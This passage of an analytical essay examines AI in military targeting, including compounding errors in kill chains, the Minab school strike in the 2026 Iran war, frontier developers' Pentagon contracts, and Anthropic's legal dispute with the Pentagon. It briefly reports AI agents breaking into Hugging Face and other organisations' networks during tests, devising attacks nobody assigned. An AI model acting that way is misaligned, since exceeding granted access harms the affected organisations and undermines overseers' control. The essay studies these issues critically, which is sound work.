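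Both countries' rules therefore accept the second premise in principle, but no general limit exists on how many wrong buildings may be hit per thousand strikes. Khlaaf and Myers West say that setting one would require deciding whom it protects and under which body of law. Until someone sets a limit, human targeting teams can't show that they meet it either.

### Errors that pass from step to step

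A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. Suppose AI performs five of these steps: it spots an object, identifies it, combines the identification with other reports, estimates how many civilians are nearby, and recommends a weapon. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and about 226 of every 1,000 recommendations would contain an error. For all five to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

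In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent. They may use the same database or the same model, and bad weather can degrade several at once. A wrong label at the second step also makes the wrong choice of weapon more likely at the fifth. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 75%, if no two steps fail on the same target, to 95%, if they always fail together. A later step may also correct an earlier error, and some errors are harmless.

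Dependence between the steps could therefore raise the chain's success rate above 77%, but dependence can make the checks much less effective. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would cut the 22.6% error rate to about 2.3%. But a reviewer who consults the same outdated database as the software will miss the errors that came from that database. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) advised the US Air Force that its tests must account for such cascading effects between AI systems.

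Khlaaf and Myers West add that errors can also affect the assessment afterwards, which an armed force uses to learn whether its tools work. They describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data. It did not account for switched-off phones or children without phones, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the danger to civilians.

### Where the performance figures come from

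In an interview for PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf said that the Air Force had a targeting model it thought was 90% accurate but that was right only 25% of the time. The original report, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021), differs slightly. In it, Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from a sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an accuracy that anyone had measured or promised.

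The corrected version is in some ways more worrying, because an operator can allow for a tool that is often wrong but cannot easily allow for one that reports just as much confidence when it is wrong. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets.

| Figure | Origin | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| 25% accurate, 90% confident | Simpson's account of one test, 2021 | Experimental program built to recognise missiles |
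| About 60% accurate, against 84% for human analysts; under 30% in bad conditions | Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, relayed by Air Force Times | Maven's image recognition |
| Ten attack plans in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes for human staff | Major General Robert Claude on an Air Force exercise, 2025 | AI planning tools |

Khlaaf also told PBS that Maven's average accuracy is as low as 50%, close to a coin flip. In the Pentagon data it is nearer 60%. The coin flip is also a poor comparison if a program has to choose among many kinds of object, because guessing would then be right much less than half the time. The gap between the software and the analysts is better evidence for Khlaaf's case.

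The planning exercise shows why speed and accuracy need to be measured separately. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* notes that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If three of its ten plans were sound, the AI still produced as many usable plans as the staff in a tiny fraction of the time, but someone then had to identify the sound ones.

The first two rows of the table concern narrow systems, so they provide little direct evidence about general-purpose models. Khlaaf told PBS that much research shows commercial general-purpose models are far less accurate than purpose-built military ones, but did not name any studies. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that training a model for many tasks increases the ways it can fail. That is plausible, but broad training might also make a model less likely to fail when the camera angle changes. Settling this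 would require testing both kinds of model on the same military task.

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project showing how armed forces rely on AI at each stage of an attack. In an interview with Democracy Now! about the project, Khlaaf said that different algorithms feed their flaws into one another and that people accept the results without checking them. This explains how errors could spread, but investigators could not learn how often they do without records of which strikes used AI.

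The American military may not have records of which strikes used AI. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped with specific strikes. Khlaaf calls such a record trivial to build. Without it, nobody can calculate how often any kind of AI makes errors in use, which strongly supports the third premise.

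### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the largest known test of AI in targeting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who describe using Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven combines radar signals, drone and satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, became part of Maven in late 2024 and so was part of the system that chose targets, but its own contribution and error rate are unknown.

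On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts are higher. The site had once been part of a military base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, the images used were seven years old, and an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database.

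Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the site because military records still labelled it an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

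| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces hit the school | UN mission; US officials on the preliminary inquiry | Well supported |
| The target record was out of date | Several news investigations; Central Command's preliminary assessment | Well supported |
| Maven recommended the site | Unnamed people involved in the review | Credible but not officially confirmed |
| Claude picked or misidentified the school | Speculation | Unproven |

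Lawfare attributes the speculation about Claude partly to timing, since Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled in public days earlier. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, consider it too narrow to ask whether an AI mistook the school for a military target. On the evidence so far, they are right. A simple program that copied the old record would have recommended the same building, so the strike is weak evidence that general-purpose models are inaccurate and much better evidence for the engineers' view that safety is a property of the whole system. A hazard analysis would have had to cover what happens when a target record is years out of date, and whether the people reviewing the target could find out.

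### The case for use and the human baseline

The most modest argument from defenders of military AI is about routine work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, argues in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* that the Air Force's success depends on spreading AI tools widely to improve operations and take over routine burdens. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* covers resupply and the scheduling of air missions, where it expects AI to save staff and time but also to create operational risks. The argument that general-purpose models are unfit for military use has no force for office work. For resupply, its force depends on what an error could do, since troops may die if a bad plan leaves them without ammunition.

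The Pentagon's main answer to concerns about AI targeting is human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation against Iran, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Critics object that people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, which is known as automation bias. Khlaaf told PBS that the military hopes to select 1,000 targets in an hour and says 20 people could do work that once took 2,000. If those 20 people reviewed all 1,000 targets in that hour, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

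Cooper also said that AI helped commanders decide faster than the enemy could react. Delay can lead to deaths, for example if a mobile launcher fires before anyone approves a strike on it. But the school was at a fixed site that had been on file for years, and the attack came on the first day of a planned campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

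The hardest argument for the critics to answer is that people make terrible mistakes without AI. Lawfare cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 US strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. AI might prevent some of these errors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how software could add phone locations, recent photographs and aid workers' reports to outdated official records. In Minab, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, which a program might have detected by comparing old and new images.

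Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a baseline, partly because AI fails in ways that people do not. Starr and other early risk analysts did not use this baseline, because they studied systems such as reactors, which do work that people cannot. Khlaaf and Myers West also hold that risk limits should apply to the harm a system causes while pursuing its purpose, regardless of who did the job before. They cite research on self-driving cars in which flawed comparisons with human drivers served to justify unreliable software.

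The point about reactors doesn't apply well to targeting, because people have always chosen targets and would do so again if the Pentagon withdrew the software. The point about different failures is stronger. If 100 analysts each make mistakes on 5% of their targets, their errors will mostly be scattered. A model with the same average error rate could be right for weeks and then wrong about hundreds of targets in one day, because every copy has the same weakness.

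Matching human performance can also be too low a standard. A program that equalled the analysts' 84% in the Pentagon data would still misidentify about one object in six. But a commander who refused the program would still rely on analysts who make mistakes just as often, so the comparison with people still matters. A sensible rule would set a fixed limit on harm and also require that analysts with the software do at least as well as analysts without it, given the same information and time.

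### Peak ability and dependable performance

In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that the neural networks behind general-purpose models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". They concluded that such models might not handle unexpected situations in war.

Taken literally, the claim is now wrong. OpenAI assesses that Astra can find previously unknown security flaws, which it can't have memorised. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also devised an attack that no one had assigned them.

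Those successes show what models can do at their best, not how reliably they do it. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. That success rate works well for an attacker, who can tell immediately when a break-in has worked and loses little when one fails. An officer who needs one correct answer about one building cannot immediately tell whether the answer is right, and may discover a mistake only after the strike.

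Performance can fall sharply and without warning when conditions differ from those in training or testing, so a weaker version of the 2025 claim holds. Simpson's missile test is an example from a narrow system. War makes the problem worse, because an enemy will use camouflage and decoys to create unfamiliar conditions. A Ukrainian drone maker quoted by Air Force Times would use autonomous targeting in large offensives where the targets are not camouflaged. An operational design domain should contain sensible limits like this one.

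### Bounded use with outside checks

Some Air Force leaders take a position between a ban and general adoption. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the service's battle-network programmes, favours restricted uses in which operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, so they can check the AI's work. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards apply the same kind of check without depending on a person's attention.

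A conventional program could check that a resupply plan delivers enough fuel to each unit and never sends a lorry further than it can drive. This check covers most of what could go wrong, so an untrusted model could reasonably write the first draft of the plan.

Checks on targeting are harder to make complete. A program could send back for review any target whose images were more than a year old, or that a public map marked as a school. The first rule would have held the Minab strike for another review. It would also add a lot of work. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so if half of them had old images, analysts would have had to order and study new ones for 170 sites daily. Neither rule would protect a family sheltering in a building that no map or database records as occupied.

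Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI verification will help little if it uses the same records as the AI that proposed the target. Checking against fresh images or outside maps would help much more. The military would still need to record which strikes used AI before it could measure any improvement. On present evidence, the argument that general-purpose models are unfit holds for selecting targets, but not for tasks where a simpler, well-tested check can catch dangerous errors before anyone acts on them.

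## Whether safety language eased developers' turn to defence work

The US military put a general-purpose model into its main targeting system before anyone had publicly shown that such models were reliable enough for the work. Khlaaf and Myers West think developers' talk about safety helped bring this about. They call this co-option because, in their view, developers took over the authority of safety engineering and used it to speed up military adoption.

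### The argument as a causal claim

The argument has four links:

1. Governments had not agreed how much risk from AI the public should bear.
2. Developers and AI safety organisations filled the gap. By warning of an arms race with China and of "existential" risks, they gained authority over what counts as safe.
3. They used that authority to replace established methods with capability evaluations and redefined safety cases.
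4. Armed forces accepted the replacements and bought models that their own standards would have kept out.

Talk of an arms race and talk of extinction would have to ease the turn to defence work in different ways. If China seems about to pull ahead, time spent on testing looks wasted. Warnings about extinction don't give anyone a reason to hurry, but they can make a developer look like the leading expert on the gravest danger, and make a mistranslated message seem minor by comparison. Khlaaf and Myers West treat both as parts of one pretext, but talk of an arms race fits a sales motive much better, since many people who warn of extinction want AI development to slow down.

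The argument does not depend on developers being insincere, because a developer that believes democracies must stay ahead in AI can still gain authority by saying so. The argument would be wrong if armed forces would have bought the same models, with the same amount of testing, had developers never mentioned safety. This is hard to check, partly because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, developers keep secret how they build the models and armed forces classify information about how they use them.

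### From a ban to classified networks

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The Intercept's September 2026 investigation, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, contrasts that ban with the contracts OpenAI and its competitors have signed since.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on military use |
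| November 2024 | Anthropic announces that it will supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies with Palantir, a data company, and Amazon |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones |
| 2025 | Google drops its own ban on AI for weapons and some surveillance |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon signs contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
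| February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks; Google and xAI also reach classified agreements in 2026, but Anthropic refuses the terms |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and xAI's Grok join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform |

The August date comes from Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

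The order of events roughly fits the co-option argument. OpenAI released the trial version of its Preparedness Framework less than a month before it dropped the ban. Anthropic and Google also published their frameworks before the first steps listed for them in the table. But the models were becoming much more useful over the same period, which would have attracted the Pentagon anyway.

xAI is a problem for the argument. It got the same size of contract as the others in July 2025, although a year later the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it an F overall and a D for its safety framework. If a reputation for safety had opened the door, xAI should have found it harder to get in. A defender of the argument could reply that the leading companies' safety talk made the whole industry respectable. That may be true, but then no comparison between companies can test it.

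### The contract papers

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit. Under the July 2025 contracts, the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, intelligence and logistics.

The contracts also allowed the Pentagon to give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, and to brief them on missions and threats. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI and join its staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

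The most relevant clauses in the contracts concern risk. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which meant predicting the dangers of their own future models. The stated reason was that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". According to the contracts, the forecasts would help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise".

Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In Khlaaf's view, developers' forecasts so far contain little evidence and emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. Khlaaf wants independent assessment instead, and doubts that companies whose models broke into other organisations' networks during tests are fit to help design safeguards.

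The clauses are the best documentary support for the second link, because in them the Pentagon accepts that developers are experts on the risks of their products. They support the fourth much more weakly. A supplier ought to tell its customer how a product might fail, and an airline buying a model for its maintenance logs would want the same information. Chauncey Starr's rule that technologists should supply the numbers but not make the decision would also allow such a forecast. The conflict of interest becomes serious if an official accepts a forecast in place of a test, and no published clause permits this.

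OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 allows its engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but its absence is weak evidence about those companies because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

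OpenAI replied that its tools support legitimate national security work, and that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.

One passage in the papers described "OpenAI Mission Models", which would be designed for national security work and have "minimal refusal rates". In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Khlaaf said this probably meant few or no safeguards. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and that the company had rejected it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in none of its active contracts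 with OpenAI.

The passage is therefore evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to. The government had not released the correct version when the article appeared, and it had redacted the corresponding section of the February contract, so outsiders cannot see what replaced the wording. The passage is also some evidence against co-option, because a buyer who asks for fewer refusals is treating the developer's safeguards as an obstacle rather than a reason to trust the product.

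### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025, the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

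Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to the Pentagon. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was more about whether a supplier could forbid such uses than about whether the Pentagon planned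 them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label the company a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, these threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which became formal on 3 March. Yet on 4 March a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

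Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| Court | Rulings in 2026 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | Blocked the measures in March; ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the label in April; ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September | The Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and had enough evidence of a security risk |

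Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals judges gave weight to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The California court had looked at one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version.

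The September ruling is the latest decision, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

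### What the refusal shows

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that safety language was not only a way to win sales. Hegseth had made his threat before Amodei refused in public, so the company knowingly took a large commercial risk. It told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. That estimate is the company's own, and Anthropic may have hoped that Hegseth was bluffing or that a principled stand would win customers elsewhere.

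However, the refusal does not address the engineers' complaint. Anthropic limited what the Pentagon could use Claude for, but did not require evidence that Claude was good enough for the uses it allowed, which included offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It refused to allow autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability, as an engineer might, but the court's account of the emails mentions no failure rate that Anthropic would have accepted.

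Anthropic could not monitor compliance with its limits either. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so it could not enforce the two bans in practice. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he did not know. A safety case depends on reports of failures in use, which Anthropic had no way to collect itself.

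The court record also complicates the claim that the armed forces bought under-tested models on the developers' word. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people.

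That is independent of the developer, but it looks much more like a capability evaluation than the military testing Khlaaf and Myers West want. They also reject human performance as a standard. So the third link may hold in a modified form. The Pentagon seems to have done its own testing using methods like the developers', though the record does not show where it got them.

Officials were also willing to buy these models without safety language hiding how little anyone understands them. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called Claude "unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, yet it was buying such models from Anthropic's competitors. If being a black box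 was a good reason to exclude Claude, it was also a reason to demand more evidence from those competitors.

Some people on opposite sides of the dispute agree that a company should not decide these matters. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI cannot keep control over lawful military uses. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was worrying for companies to set the limits on targets or safeguards when that is the duty of states. They would presumably disagree about what should replace the company's judgement. A contract for "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the Pentagon, but a use can be lawful even if the model is not reliable enough for it.

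### Other explanations

Revenue is the simplest alternative explanation. The Pentagon's budget is nearly a trillion dollars, and a $200 million contract could lead to much larger ones. Revenue explains why all four companies wanted defence work and why three accepted terms that Anthropic refused, but it is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal.

Government pressure explains the events of 2026 better than the earlier ones. Hegseth's order and threats show how hard the Pentagon pushed for contracts without limits. But OpenAI dropped its ban two years before that order, and the first partnerships date from 2024.

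A sincere belief that democracies should lead in AI best fits Anthropic's behaviour. Amodei said publicly that AI can undermine democratic values "in a narrow set of cases", which is consistent with supplying the military for most purposes and refusing two. There is less evidence about the other companies, since none faced the same public test. This explanation also overlaps with co-option, because companies that sincerely believe in an AI race could still persuade officials to test less.

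The Pentagon may also have wanted the models simply because they were useful. Hegseth praised Claude for what it could do. The January order requiring "any lawful use" had a subsection on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A safety framework is unlikely to have won over a buyer with that attitude. Arms-race talk could still have influenced the Pentagon, so this evidence counts mainly against the part of the argument about existential risk.

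These causes can all operate at once, and the useful question is how much each one contributed. Different records would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety language gave developers authority | Approval files that cite a developer's framework or evaluations in place of military testing |
| Revenue | Sales forecasts that executives discussed just before they changed a policy on military use |
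| Government pressure | Requests or threats from officials in 2023 and 2024, before the first changes |
| Belief in democratic advantage | Decisions to take unprofitable defence work, or to refuse profitable work for countries the company considers undemocratic |
| Demand for useful tools | Tender scores in which ability and price decided the result and safety counted for little |

One decision file is already public, but it concerns Anthropic's exclusion rather than the approval of a model. A four-page memo contained the government's whole rationale. Judge Lin found that the file did not discuss the Pentagon's ability to test Claude before use, or explain why such tests would miss the dangers the memo described. The file shows that officials can make a major decision about a model without citing test results, but it does not show that they relied on a developer's safety claims.

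The best comparison would be between the approval files for a frontier developer's general-purpose model and an ordinary defence contractor's narrow program, both used for the same military function, such as translating intercepted messages. If officials required fewer tests of the general-purpose model and cited the developer's evaluations as the reason, this would be the evidence that the co-option argument now lacks. If they tested both products lightly, haste at the Pentagon would be a better explanation. If they tested both to the full military standard, the model was not under-tested for that function, whatever its developer had said about safety.
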